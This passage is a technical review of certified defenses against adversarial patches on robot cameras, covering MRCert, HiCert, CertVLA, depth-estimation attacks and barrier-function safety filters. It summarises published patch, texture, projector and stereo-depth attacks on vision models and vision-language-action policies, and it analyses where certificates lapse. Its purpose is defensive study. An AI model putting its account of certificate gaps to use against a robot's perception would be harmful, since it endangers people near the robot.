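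Masking defenses are more accurate on clean images, but the obvious run-time version of their check can't confirm a label recovered from an attacked image. Without the true label, the robot could take the network's label for the unmasked frame and check that every pair of masks leaves it unchanged. Suppose a patch changes that label from "laptop" to "book". If the clean image would have passed the check, the copy whose mask hides the patch still gets the label "laptop", so the labels disagree and the frame gets no certificate. Zhou and colleagues prove that this happens with every patch that changes the network's label for a certifiable image. The robot could still treat the missing certificate as an alert.

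### How MRCert certifies a patched frame

MRCert solves this by applying up to four masks at once. It chooses a label as follows:

1. If every pair of masks leaves the network's label for the unmasked frame unchanged, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a singly masked copy whose label survives any two further masks, and returns that copy's label.
3. If there is none, it looks for a doubly masked copy whose label survives any two further masks.
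4. If that fails too, it returns the label for the unmasked frame.

A label from step 1 gets a certificate if it also stays the same under every combination of three masks. A label from step 2 gets one if at least one single-mask copy of the image keeps its label under every combination of three more masks. Labels from the last two steps never get a certificate.

The extra masks are necessary because the certificate has to cover every image in A(I′). If the frame already contains a patch, some of those images contain two patches, the real one and a hypothetical one elsewhere.

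Suppose again that a patch on a laptop produces the label "book", that masking the patch restores "laptop", and that any three further masks leave that label in place. If any other patch-sized region of the frame is repainted, some mask hides that region. With both masks applied, the repainted image is identical to the original frame under the same masks. It therefore gets the label "laptop" and keeps it under any two further masks, so the search succeeds by step 3 at the latest. No other label can be returned in the first three steps, because it would have to stay the same when these two masks are added, and they change it to "laptop". MRCert thus returns "laptop" for every repainting, including the one that restores the clean image.

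An offline test can estimate how often run-time certification will work. If a clean image keeps its label under every combination of four masks, the image and all its patched versions get that label and a run-time certificate. Zhou and colleagues call the share of images that pass with the correct label "round-trip certified accuracy". The table gives their ImageNet results. VOT is a band-voting defense to which they added Yatsura and colleagues' run-time certificate.

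| Defense and patch side | Correct on clean images | Correct, and no patch can change the label | Correct, and the certificate also survives every patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOT, 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| PatchCURE, 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
| MRCert, 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| VOT, 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE, 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
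| MRCert, 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Against the larger patch, only about one image in six has a certificate that an attacker can't remove. A shorter list of categories helps a lot. With the same patch, MRCert's share was 66.7% on the ten easy categories of ImageNette. On CIFAR-10 it was 28.2%, slightly below VOT's 28.6%.

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images from each dataset. On ImageNet with 16-pixel patches, MRCert returned and certified the correct label for 35.1% of the images on which the patch fooled the undefended network. PatchCURE certified none, as the theorem requires. With 32-pixel patches, the figures were 24.8% and zero. PatchCURE returned the correct label more often, for 62.2% of the patched images versus 49.0% for MRCert. A robot using MRCert therefore gets fewer correct answers but can identify some of them as reliable. The attack targeted the shared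 network and ignored the masking rules, so an attack aimed at MRCert itself might lower its results further, though not below the guaranteed share.

### Certified labels that are false

The certificate guarantees only that the label matches the one MRCert would give the clean image, and that label may be wrong. If MRCert would misclassify a clean image of a laptop as a book, it can certify "book".

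This error is systematic for small hazards. Suppose the network classifies whether a blade is visible, and the blade is small enough to fit under one mask. Even with no patch in view, the network outputs "yes" for the unmasked frame and "no" for the copy with the blade masked. Further masks do not change that "no", because the blade is already hidden. MRCert therefore discards the correct answer, returns "no" and certifies it. The certificate is valid because a patch could have added a blade to an image of an empty counter, and the defense cannot distinguish the two cases.

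A filter should relax a constraint because of a certified "no" only if the hazard is too large for the masks to hide. A certified "yes" is safer to use because acting on it only adds a constraint. Reporting a blade after any "yes" would avoid the error but bring back the false alarms that an attacker can trigger at will.

### Alerts that also catch unstable images

Masking defenses such as Minority Reports classify masked copies of an image and raise an alert when the labels disagree. The certificate for this rule requires every copy of the clean image with one mask to get the true label, and many images fail this test. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50 km/h sign that a network reads correctly until certain masks make it look like a 100 km/h sign. An attacker can put a patch under one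 of those masks and make the network label all the other copies "100" as well, so the labels agree and the defense raises no alert.

The HiCert method also uses the network's confidence in each label. It raises an alert if any masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked frame, or gets the same label with confidence below a threshold τ. It certifies an image if every masked copy with a false label has confidence below τ.

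This suffices because the copy whose mask hides the patch is identical to a masked copy of the clean image. If that copy's label is true, it differs from the attacked frame's false label and causes an alert. If the copy's label is false, its confidence is below τ, so it causes an alert even if its label matches the frame's.

The table shows results on ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch. The network alone labelled 82.5% of the images correctly. False alerts are a share of the correctly labelled clean images, and the other columns are shares of all images.

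| Alert rule | Correct and certified | False alerts | Correct, certified and free of alerts when clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.7 | 81.2% | 37.6% | 51.5% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

At τ = 0.8, HiCert certifies almost every image that the network labels correctly. It certifies 12.7 percentage points more images than the older rule does with the same network. The best earlier result Zhou and colleagues cite is 74.6%, for a method called ViP, which uses its own network.

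Judging by the last column, the gain looks much less useful for a robot. All the additional certified images raise an alert even without a patch. A rule that always raised an alert would certify every image, and HiCert approaches that rule as τ approaches 1. The share of images that the robot could both use and trust falls from 69.3% to 42.4%.

Stricter alerts make the absence of an alert better evidence that a label is correct. Among clean images without an alert, 97.5% had the correct label at τ = 0.8, compared with 91.3% under the older rule. In a test with real attacks on ImageNet, HiCert caught every harmful version that the attack produced for 94% of images, compared with 67.2% for the older rule. But a missing alert is not a run-time certificate, because HiCert's certification test uses the true label, which the robot doesn't have. The robot can compute the alert but can't check whether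 the guarantee covers the scene in front of it.

Cluttered scenes are particularly hard to certify. Zhou and colleagues found that many of the images HiCert couldn't certify even at τ = 0.9 contained two objects from different categories, so masking one made the network predict the other's category. Kitchen counters nearly always hold objects from different categories. Zhou and colleagues suggest adapting the method to give a separate answer for each category, but have not yet done so.

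### What to do after an alert

Zhou and colleagues propose switching to a fallback strategy after an alert, or taking several pictures in quick succession before deciding. More pictures help if false alerts come and go between frames, but not if the robot stands still and a harmless object looks ambiguous from that angle, because nearly identical frames will keep raising the same alert. If the robot resumes after just one frame without an alert, each picture also gives an attacker another chance, since the alert is guaranteed only when the clean version of that frame is certifiable.

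The fallback can use information that the patch hasn't affected. A robot with a separate depth sensor can treat every solid surface as an obstacle and apply the strictest semantic limits, such as keeping a cup upright and away from everything below it. The robot can also move the camera until the sheet and the suspected hazard no longer overlap, as long as the motion stays within space already confirmed to be clear.

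Another option is to keep using the hazard positions from before the alert, which works for a laptop but not for a person. In the running example, the robot is 1 m from the hazard and has a margin of 0.7 m. If the hazard is a person walking toward the robot at 1 m/s, that margin is gone in 0.7 seconds even if the robot has already stopped.

Stopping is dangerous when the robot can't safely stay in its current state. An arm that freezes while tilting a pan of hot oil keeps pouring. One that freezes while holding a spray can over a lit stove lets the can heat up. A mobile robot may stop in the path of a forklift or block an emergency exit, and a drone that cuts its motors falls. Even where standing still is safe, a moving robot needs room to brake. From 1 m/s, with a deceleration of 2 m/s², it travels another 0.25 m.

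These robots need a safe end state and a route to it before any alert occurs. An arm might level the pan, retrace its recent path and set the pan down on a surface it has already checked. An attacker can trigger the alert at any moment by revealing a patch, so the fallback has to be safe to start from every state the robot enters.

### Certifying actions instead of labels

A vision-language-action policy does not output a list of hazards that a certificate could protect, so CertVLA certifies the robot's motion. At each query, the policy receives images from an external camera and a wrist camera and the robot's joint state. It returns a short sequence of actions, and the robot executes the first few before the next query. The threat model allows one patch of bounded size in each camera view, and each patch may move between queries.

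CertVLA measures how much each second mask changes the action sequence for a singly masked image, called the anchor. An action consists of several numbers, such as the gripper's velocity in each direction. For each number, CertVLA divides the change by the largest change possible from the anchor's value within the permitted range. It then averages the results over all the numbers and steps the robot will execute.

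Suppose a velocity can range from −1 to 1 and the anchor's value is 0.5. The largest possible change is 1.5, from 0.5 down to −1. If a second mask lowers the value to 0.2, the normalized change is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2.

Averaging makes the distance insensitive to brief but serious changes. If the robot executes eight steps of seven numbers each, the average covers 56 values. If the gripper opens fully for one step instead of staying shut, the distance increases by only 1/56, or about 0.02, even though the robot could drop a knife.

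CertVLA then divides each distance by the 95th percentile of the distances for that pair of masks in a set of clean episodes. A score of 2 therefore means the distance is twice that percentile.

### The threshold and the acceptance rule

CertVLA accepts an anchor if its score stays at or below a threshold τ for every second mask. This τ is unrelated to HiCert's confidence threshold. Lu and colleagues set τ using another set of clean episodes. For each query, they find the lowest threshold at which at least one anchor would pass. The episode's score is the highest of these thresholds, which is high enough for every query to pass.

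They then sort the n episode scores and choose the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is conformal calibration, a standard statistical method which guarantees that a new clean episode passes with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee requires the new episode to be exchangeable with the calibration episodes, meaning roughly that it comes from the same mix of tasks and conditions, so the guarantee would not cover episodes in a new kitchen.

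At run time, CertVLA tests the anchors one by one. It drops an anchor as soon as a second mask pushes its score above τ, and executes the first anchor that passes every test. This keeps the executed action within the calibrated distance of a patch-free reference, which is the policy's action for the clean image under two masks.

If no anchor passes, CertVLA still executes the one with the lowest score recorded before rejection and marks the action as uncertified. A more cautious system could treat that mark as an alert, because it is available before the robot acts.

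An episode is certified only if every query in it passes. The robot can't determine this at the start of a task, but while it runs it can check whether all its actions so far have been certified.

### Half of clean episodes may fail

Lu and colleagues set α to 0.5 in all their main experiments, which allows the calibrated check to reject up to half of all clean episodes. A smaller α would raise τ and let more clean episodes pass, but certified actions could then differ more from the patch-free reference. With α at 0.5, a robot that stopped whenever the check failed might leave half of its unattacked tasks unfinished.

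When scores rarely tie, conformal calibration gives a pass rate close to 1 − α, so about half of new episodes should fail. Yet for one policy, 94% of attacked episodes in simulation were both successful and certified. Either the test episodes were easier to certify than the calibration episodes, or many scores tied. In both cases, α is a poor guide to how often a robot will have a certificate on a particular task.

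### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Lu and colleagues tested four policies on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten manipulation tasks each. The table gives averages over the suites. Certified success means the robot completed the task and every query passed. The texture attacks change the surface of an object instead of adding a flat patch, and the certificate covers them if the altered area fits within the size limit.

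| Policy | Patch: success | Patch: certified success | Texture: success | Texture: certified success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

The results behind these averages vary widely. On the suite that tests spatial relations, π0 completed 82% of patched episodes but only 36% with a certificate. On the suite of long tasks with altered textures, the two OpenVLA policies succeeded in only 37% and 40% of episodes. Larger masks or a larger permitted patch reduced both success and certification rates.

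*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense without a certificate. It finds regions that attract unusual attention inside the policy, tries different ways of covering them, and keeps the edit that best restores normal attention and confident actions. Against one patch attack on LIBERO, it raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% to 52.9%, compared with 68.75% for the undefended policy without an attack. With the same settings, success rates under three other attacks ranged from 38.3% to 54.6%. These results are lower than CertVLA's, but Zhu and colleagues didn't retrain the policy, and the two evaluations used different OpenVLA models and patches. The variation among attacks is more informative than this comparison, because without a certificate there is no guaranteed minimum success rate under a new attack.

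Lu and colleagues also tested CertVLA on a real arm with π0.5, in ten trials of a pick-and-place task. The policy succeeded in 90% of trials without a patch and 40% with one. CertVLA raised success under attack to 60%, and 30% of trials were both successful and certified.

The improvement is two more successes in ten trials. If the true success rate were 50% with and without the defense, the defended runs would still have at least two more successes in about a quarter of such experiments. The result is encouraging but weak evidence that CertVLA helps on real hardware. Only three of the six successful runs had a certificate throughout. The certified figure also excludes failed tasks, so it doesn't show how many certified runs failed.

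### Agreement is not safety

The certificate alone doesn't show that the robot will complete its task. Lu and colleagues' proof of success assumes that a run succeeds whenever all its actions stay within the calibrated distance, and the robot can't check that assumption while running. Safety would need a further condition, since a robot can hit someone and still complete its task.

The acceptance rule can even reject images that show a hazard and accept one in which a mask hides it. Suppose a person's hand lies in the arm's path, the policy steers around the hand when it is visible, and one mask can cover it. If an anchor leaves the hand visible, adding the mask that covers it removes the detour, so the action changes sharply. That anchor fails if the calibration episodes contained no hand there, because the normal scale for that pair of masks is then small. The anchor whose own mask covers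 the hand passes, because the policy takes the direct path whichever second mask is added. CertVLA would then execute and certify a motion through the hand, even with no patch in the scene.

The policy may also be unsafe even when nothing is hidden from it. In Hu and colleagues' simulations, the unfiltered policy had collisions in most episodes without any attack. An action close to such a policy's normal choice can pass CertVLA's check and still cause a collision.

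Small permitted errors can also add up. The certificate compares actions only from the state the robot has reached, not whole trajectories. If the tolerance allowed a sideways error of 2 mm per query and the policy didn't correct the drift, a patch that always pushed in the same direction could move the gripper 10 cm off course in 50 queries, even though every query would pass. Ruling out a collision requires a limit on the robot's distance from the hazard, which CertVLA doesn't measure.

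## From certified boxes to distances in the robot's workspace

A certified detector reports boxes in pixels, and its certificate covers patches only up to a size set in pixels. A barrier function works in metres, so connecting the two takes a conversion in each direction. The size of the sheet an attacker can print must be converted from metres to pixels to determine which certificates apply. Each certified box must then be converted from pixels to a region of the workspace that is sure to contain the hazard.

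### The image size of a printed sheet

In the standard pinhole camera model, a flat object *a* metres wide that faces the camera at distance *Z* appears *fa*/*Z* pixels wide, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. The table assumes a 640 × 480 image and a focal length of 600 pixels. The last column is for a sheet the same size as the one in Wang and colleagues' robot experiment.

| Distance | Side of a 10 cm patch | Share of the image | Share for an 18 cm sheet |
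|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 60 pixels | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| 0.77 m | 78 pixels | 2.0% | 6.4% |
| 0.5 m | 120 pixels | 4.7% | 15% |
| 0.3 m | 200 pixels | 13% | 42% |

A certificate for square patches that cover up to a share ρ of an image with N pixels holds only while the patch's side is at most √(ρN) pixels. It lapses when the camera comes closer than

Z = fa/√(ρN)

For a 10 cm patch and a 2% certificate, this distance is about 0.77 m. The robot in the running example has its camera at the front and may approach to 0.3 m, so it would drive the last 47 cm without a certificate. Xiang and colleagues' main results for ObjectSeeker assume a 1% patch. That certificate would hold only down to 1.08 m, which is farther away than the example's starting point. A 10% certificate would hold down to 0.34 m.

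ObjectSeeker can still run at closer range, but a certified recall measured for 1% patches no longer applies. At 0.3 m, the defender needs a new evaluation for 13% patches. Published attacks on robots also use patches above 1%. In simulation, Wang and colleagues' default patch measured 42 × 42 pixels, or 3.5% of OpenVLA's 224 × 224 input image.

The defender can shorten the lapse distance by moving the camera or changing its lens. Mounting the camera 47 cm behind the robot's front would keep it 0.77 m from the hazard when the robot stops. A lens with half the focal length would halve the lapse distance, but the hazard would then cover only a quarter as many pixels. Neither change helps against a patch closer than the hazard. A 1 cm sticker 3 cm from the lens looks as large as a 10 cm patch at 30 cm. The threat model therefore needs both a maximum patch size and a minimum distance between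 the camera and any surface an attacker can reach.

### Tilted sheets and wrist cameras

A patch may need a larger certified square when it is rotated, tilted or near the image border than when it is upright and facing the camera. When the 10 cm patch is turned by 45°, it still covers 1.2% of the image at 1 m, but the smallest upright square around it is 85 pixels wide and covers 2.3%, so a certificate for upright squares of 2% doesn't include it. Leaning the patch backward makes it look shorter but can bring one edge nearer, and a flat image stretches objects close to its border.

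The projection formula gives a bound for every orientation. A patch with diagonal D, whose nearest point is at depth Z along the camera's axis, always fits inside an upright square with side

fD/(Z cos θ)

where θ is the angle from the camera's axis to the side edge of the image, about 28° here. With this bound, a 2% certificate covers a 10 cm patch in any orientation only beyond 1.23 m. At 0.3 m, the certificate would have to cover squares that fill a third of the image.

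A safety argument can't rely on patches failing from the side, even though real patches often work less well there. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and took about 300 photographs of each scene. Within 1 m, the patch made an image classifier return the attacker's chosen label in 63% of photographs at viewing angles below 15°, in 30% between 15° and 45°, and in 0.2% at larger angles. But between 1 m and 3 m, it succeeded in 67% of photographs beyond 45°, slightly more than from the front. These figures are averages across patches that Yuan and Zhang each optimised for a single view. An attacker who expects the robot to approach from the side can optimise for that view.

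A wrist camera is the hardest case because the arm brings it within centimetres of the objects it handles. At 12.5 cm, a 10 cm patch fills the full height of the image, and any mask that covers it also hides most of the scene. In the image from a fixed camera 1.2 m above the counter, the same patch is 50 pixels across and covers 0.8% of the image, wherever the arm goes. The fixed camera is therefore the better source for the list of hazards, unless the arm lifts an object with a patch on it toward the lens.

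### Light outside the patch

The threat model assumes the attacker changes only the pixels inside the mask. A real sheet also casts a shadow, tints nearby surfaces with reflected light, and may appear again in a window or polished counter. That second image counts as another patch, so a certificate for one patch doesn't cover it. A shadow can fall well outside the sheet, and the mask would have to include it.

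When a bright sheet enters the view, automatic exposure darkens every pixel, which no patch certificate allows for. Locking the exposure and white balance prevents this. A border of a few pixels around each mask accounts for lens blur.

An attacker can use a projector instead of a sheet. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) shone optimised patterns of light onto an object and made parts of it disappear from a network's depth estimate. A patch certificate covers such an attack only if all the altered light falls within an allowed region.

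The model overstates a physical attacker's abilities in another respect. Xiang and colleagues point out that they let the attacker choose any pixel values, regardless of the limits of printing and lighting, which makes their certificates more conservative than a physical attack requires. This provides some safety margin for changes inside the patch, but none for changes outside it.

### How far a hazard can extend beyond its box

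ObjectSeeker's certificate guarantees that some reported box covers more than a fraction T of the true object's box. A safety filter needs a bound on how far the object may extend beyond the reported box. Xiang and colleagues don't derive this bound, but it follows from the definition of IoA.

Let the true box be W pixels wide and H pixels high, and let the reported box be w pixels wide. The two boxes overlap in a rectangle u pixels wide and v pixels high.

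1. The guarantee means that uv > TWH. The overlap can't be taller than the true box, so v ≤ H and therefore u > TW.
2. The overlap can't be wider than the reported box, so u ≤ w. The true width is therefore less than w/T.
3. The uncovered width is W − u, which is less than (1 − T)W and so less than (1 − T)w/T. All of it may lie on one side.

The same argument gives the margin above and below the box. The table shows the result for a reported box 60 pixels wide, which corresponds to 10 cm at a depth of 1 m.

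| Guaranteed share T | True width is below | Margin on each side | Margin at 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 pixels | 40 pixels | 7 cm |
| 0.5 | 120 pixels | 60 pixels | 10 cm |
| 0.31 | 194 pixels | 134 pixels | 22 cm |
| 0.1 | 600 pixels | 540 pixels | 90 cm |
| 0 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

At T = 0.5, the filter has to assume that a hazard could occupy any part of a region three times as wide and three times as high as the box. It has to enlarge every box on the list this way because the guarantee doesn't identify which one overlaps the hazard. An attacker who adds a large false box can therefore block much of the workspace.

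Moving closer doesn't reduce the margin in metres. At 0.5 m, the same object's box is 120 pixels wide, so the margin doubles to 120 pixels, which is still 10 cm.

The last row matters because ObjectSeeker's published certified recall mostly uses T = 0, where a finite margin requires a known maximum object size. If no hazard in the workspace is longer than 40 cm, a hazard that touches the box extends less than 40 cm beyond it. With T = 0.5, the size limit gives a margin of (1 − T) × 40 = 20 cm, which is smaller than the margin from the table's formula for any box wider than 20 cm. A limit that depends on the object's category, such as 25 cm for a cup, is safe only if the certificate also covers the label.

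These margins apply to the box around the part of the object that the camera would see without the patch, so they don't cover parts hidden by other objects, such as a knife blade behind a bowl.

### Depth estimated from a patched image

A box gives only the direction to a hazard. For a robot driving straight at the hazard, the distance d in the barrier function is the depth, and the margins above barely affect it. ObjectSeeker's certificate doesn't cover depth, so an attacker may be able to leave the box intact and make the hazard appear farther away.

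Some systems estimate depth from a single colour image with a neural network that relies on indirect cues, such as an object's apparent size and its surroundings. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) attributes an inherent weakness in these networks to such cues and presents what it calls the first attack on them in real scenes with printed patches. Its attack concentrates the errors around the patch. Later attacks affected more of the object. *SAAM* (2023) reports a mean depth error of almost 60%, with nearly all of the target region affected. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024), different patches moved a vehicle forward or backward in the depth map or made it vanish into the background. Very strong light weakened the printed patches because the camera could no longer capture their details.

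Suppose a patch makes the hazard in the running example look 60% farther away at every distance. The filter then stops the robot at an estimated distance of 0.3 m, when the true distance is 0.19 m. This breaks the limit but doesn't cause a collision. If the patch instead hides the hazard, so that the estimate is the distance to a wall 3 m behind it, the estimate is still 3 m when the robot touches the hazard, and the filter never slows the robot below 1 m/s.

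### Why a depth camera may not be independent

A separate depth camera seems to avoid the problem, but many depth cameras also depend on what a surface looks like. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and finds each point in both. If B is the distance between the lenses and δ is the shift of the point between the two pictures, in pixels, then

Z = fB/δ

With a focal length f of 600 pixels and a baseline B of 5 cm, a point 1 m away shifts by 30 pixels. If a pattern repeats every 10 pixels, a shift of 20 or 10 pixels matches almost as well, which would put the point at 1.5 m or 3 m.

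*DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025) turned this ambiguity into a patch attack. Repeating a texture alone didn't work. In a digital test on street scenes, the stereo network RAFT-Stereo estimated that such a patch, 7 m away, was at 7.1 m. Separating the copies with a grid of gaps raised the estimate to 14.1 m. Xing and colleagues then optimised the texture and the gaps together to make the patch seem infinitely far away. Against another network, STTR, about 92% of the patch's pixels met their criterion for a successful attack, compared with less than 5% for patterns adapted from earlier work.

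They also tested printed patches on an Intel RealSense D435i, a commercial stereo depth camera. The patches visibly disrupted its depth maps, including when the sheet was rotated, but the results are reported only as images, with no errors given in metres. Another attack, *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), caused large matching errors in the patch region in a driving simulator and in the real world, under varied conditions. This is good evidence that a printed sheet can corrupt a stereo camera's depth estimates, but it doesn't show how large the error can be at the distances in a kitchen.

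Brunke and colleagues used the Femto Bolt, a time-of-flight camera, which measures how long its own light takes to return. This kind of camera doesn't match patterns between two pictures, so the attack in *DepthVanish* has no direct equivalent. Very dark, shiny or transparent materials can still distort its readings, and an attacker may choose the material as well as the printed pattern.

Using the median depth inside a box as the hazard's distance fails if a patch covers more than half of the box. A safer rule is to use the smallest depth anywhere in the enlarged box. If the patch corrupts only the readings on its own surface, making them larger has no effect as long as some uncovered part of the hazard is as close as the covered part. Otherwise, the measured distance can be too large by as much as the covered part sticks out toward the robot. For example, if a sheet covers a pan handle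 that sticks out 15 cm, the depth taken from the rest of the pan can be up to 15 cm too large. The rule will also slow the robot when there is a harmless object in front of the hazard or a single false near reading.

### Camera poses and matching boxes

The system also needs the camera's position and orientation relative to the robot. A rotation error of 0.5° moves a point 1 m away by about 9 mm, and an error in the camera's position shifts every point by the size of that error. If depth comes from a second camera, a similar rotation error between the two cameras can cause the system to use the depth of the wall beside a hazard instead of the hazard's own depth. A margin of about 5 pixels around the box compensates for a 0.5° error.

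Brunke and colleagues obtained camera poses from visual-inertial SLAM, which estimates the camera's motion from its images and a motion sensor. A patch might therefore corrupt the pose too. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which patches disrupted visual SLAM. On a robot arm, the joint angles give the pose of a wrist camera without images.

With several views, the system has to determine which boxes show the same object. Brunke and colleagues match objects by their geometry and by the similarity of their CLIP vectors, both of which come from the images. If a patch prevents a match, the map may contain the same laptop twice, which only restricts the robot further. If a patch causes a false match, the system may merge two hazards and leave one unprotected. Keeping the hazards from every view, without letting one view delete or move a hazard found by another, avoids these false merges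 but creates more false obstacles.

Certified boxes are too coarse for two cameras to replace the depth sensor by triangulation. Suppose two parallel cameras stand 50 cm apart, and a hazard 1 m away gets a box 60 pixels wide in each image. The centres of the boxes differ by 300 pixels. With T = 0.5, any point of the hazard may lie up to 90 pixels from the centre of each box, so the true difference may be anywhere from 120 to 480 pixels, which puts the depth between 0.63 m and 2.5 m. A filter could safely use the lower value, but only if the guarantee holds for both boxes and they belong to the same object.

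### The error bound in metres

The controller needs a limit on how far any part of the hazard can be from its reported position. Let Z be the measured depth, ε the largest depth error, and m the margin in pixels. Let x be the distance in pixels from the image's centre to the edge of the reported box. A rotation error of φ radians moves a point at distance R by at most φR, and t is the largest error in the camera's position. The hazard then extends sideways beyond the reported box by at most

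E_side = (Z + ε)m/f + xε/f + φR + t

and the error along the camera's axis is at most

E_depth = ε + φR + t

The first two terms of E_side come from multiplying an uncertain direction by an uncertain depth. The table applies the formulas to a box 60 pixels wide at the centre of the image, with T = 0.5 and a measured depth of 1 m. The depth and calibration values are illustrative.

| Source of error | Assumed limit | Sideways | Along the axis | Condition |
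|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 60 pixels | 10.2 cm | None | The object has a certificate for this T and patch size |
| Depth | 2 cm | 0.1 cm | 2.0 cm | The limit holds with a patch in view |
| Camera rotation | 0.5° | 0.9 cm | 0.9 cm | The camera has not shifted since calibration |
| Camera position | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm | The pose does not depend on patched images |
| Total | | 11.7 cm | 3.4 cm | All of the above |

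An arm that passes beside the hazard has to allow for about 12 cm, while a robot that drives straight at it has to allow for about 3 cm. Both figures apply to the moment the camera took the picture, so a moving hazard needs a further allowance.

The conditions in the first two rows are the hardest to meet. A robot can't check at run time whether a particular box has a certificate, and few objects have one at T = 0.5 when the patch may lie on them. No proof supports the depth limit. An engineer can measure a 2 cm error on ordinary surfaces, but a repeating pattern that makes a distance of 1 m measure as 1.5 m produces an error of 50 cm. Setting ε to 50 cm would cover that one pattern, but the robot would then have to treat every hazard measured at 0.8 m as if it were at the 0.3 m limit.

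## Combining certified detections with barrier functions

Several extensions of barrier functions guarantee safety when the filter has a bound in metres on the error in a hazard's reported position, such as the 3.4 cm derived above for a robot driving straight at the hazard. If a patch certificate could supply this bound, the proofs about the detector and the robot's motion would combine into one.

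### A barrier condition with a margin for error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derived a barrier condition for a robot that only has an estimate x̂ of its true state x. If the two differ by at most ε, the command u must satisfy

∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

This is the ordinary barrier condition at the estimated state x̂, apart from the term that contains ε. L₁ limits how fast ∇h·f changes with the state, L₂ does the same for α(h), and L₃ for ∇h·g, the effect of a command on h. Since x̂ and x are at most ε apart, the condition can differ between them by at most ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖). A command that satisfies the ordinary condition at x̂ with this much to spare therefore also satisfies it at x, and the robot stays safe.

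In the running example, the robot moves only when commanded, and a given speed always shortens the distance at the same rate, so L₁ and L₃ are zero. With α(h) = h, L₂ is 1 per second. If the measured distance can be off by up to 0.2 m, the permitted speed at a measured distance of 1 m falls from 0.7 to 0.5 m/s. The robot stops at a measured distance of 0.5 m, when the true distance is between 0.3 and 0.7 m.

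The term with ‖u‖ matters for an arm that passes beside a hazard. If the hazard is 0.5 m away and its position is uncertain by 0.1 m, its direction is uncertain by about 12° either way. A motion that seems to pass the hazard may then bring the arm closer to it, at a rate that increases with the arm's speed. The term makes the constraint nonlinear, but the problem stays convex, so standard solvers can solve it at every control step.

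If ε is too large, no command may satisfy the condition. Dean and colleagues derive the largest error for which a command still exists and use it as an accuracy target for the vision model. They also describe a common workaround, a slack variable that lets the filter violate the constraint with a large penalty. The program then always has a solution, but it may not be safe.

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled robot that had to keep its pitch angle within limits. In the first test, they subtracted 0.2 from every measurement of the angle. The ordinary filter let the robot leave the safe set, while the robust filter with ε = 0.2 kept it inside. In the second, a model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the robot's position and pitch from camera images, and only the robust filter kept the robot safe. The error in that run reached 0.201, slightly above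 the assumed bound, so the theorem didn't strictly cover it. They also estimated the three constants from a grid of sampled states but didn't prove them. The tests support the method for errors of about the expected size, but neither involved an adversarial image.

### Robust barrier functions

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, object that a measurement-robust barrier function may not exist even when an ordinary one does, and that the filter must know the error bound in advance. Their alternative, the robust barrier function, uses a different margin:

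∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) ≥ −α(h(x̂)) + ρ(‖∇h(x̂)·g(x̂)‖)

A simple choice is ρ(y) = a₁y + a₂y², where the designer picks the positive constants a₁ and a₂. The margin is zero wherever commands have no effect on h, so any ordinary barrier function also works as a robust one if the robot's commands have no limits.

An error in the estimated state causes a small error in the filter's command. Let δ be the largest such command error. If δ is at most a₁, the robot stays in the original safe set. If δ is larger, the robot stays in an enlarged set, in which h can fall as low as −(δ − a₁)²/(4a₂) when α(h) = h. The filter can run without a value for δ, but determining the size of the enlarged set requires one.

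Suppose a₁ and a₂ are both 0.1 in the running example. The margin is then 0.2 m/s, and the speed limit at 1 m is again 0.5 m/s. If the measured distance is 0.3 m too long, the speed limit is 0.3 m/s too high, so δ is 0.3. The formula gives h ≥ −0.1 m, so the robot can come no closer than 0.2 m to the hazard. A repeating pattern that makes 1 m measure as 1.5 m causes an error of 0.5 m, and the formula then gives h ≥ −0.4 m. The hazard is at h = −0.3 m, so the enlarged set includes a collision.

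### A conditional proof of safety

With several hazards, each has its own barrier function. The robot stays clear of all of them if three conditions hold:

1. At every control step, the filter's list contains every relevant hazard, and each hazard's true position lies within the stated error bound.
2. At the start, every barrier function is non-negative.
3. At every control step, the robot can execute some command that satisfies all the robust constraints together.

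Such a command satisfies the ordinary barrier condition for each hazard at its true position, by Dean and colleagues' argument, so no barrier function can fall below zero. The command may jump when the list changes abruptly between frames, but the robot's position still changes continuously, so h can't jump past zero for a static hazard. The proof also assumes that the model of the robot's motion is correct and delays are negligible.

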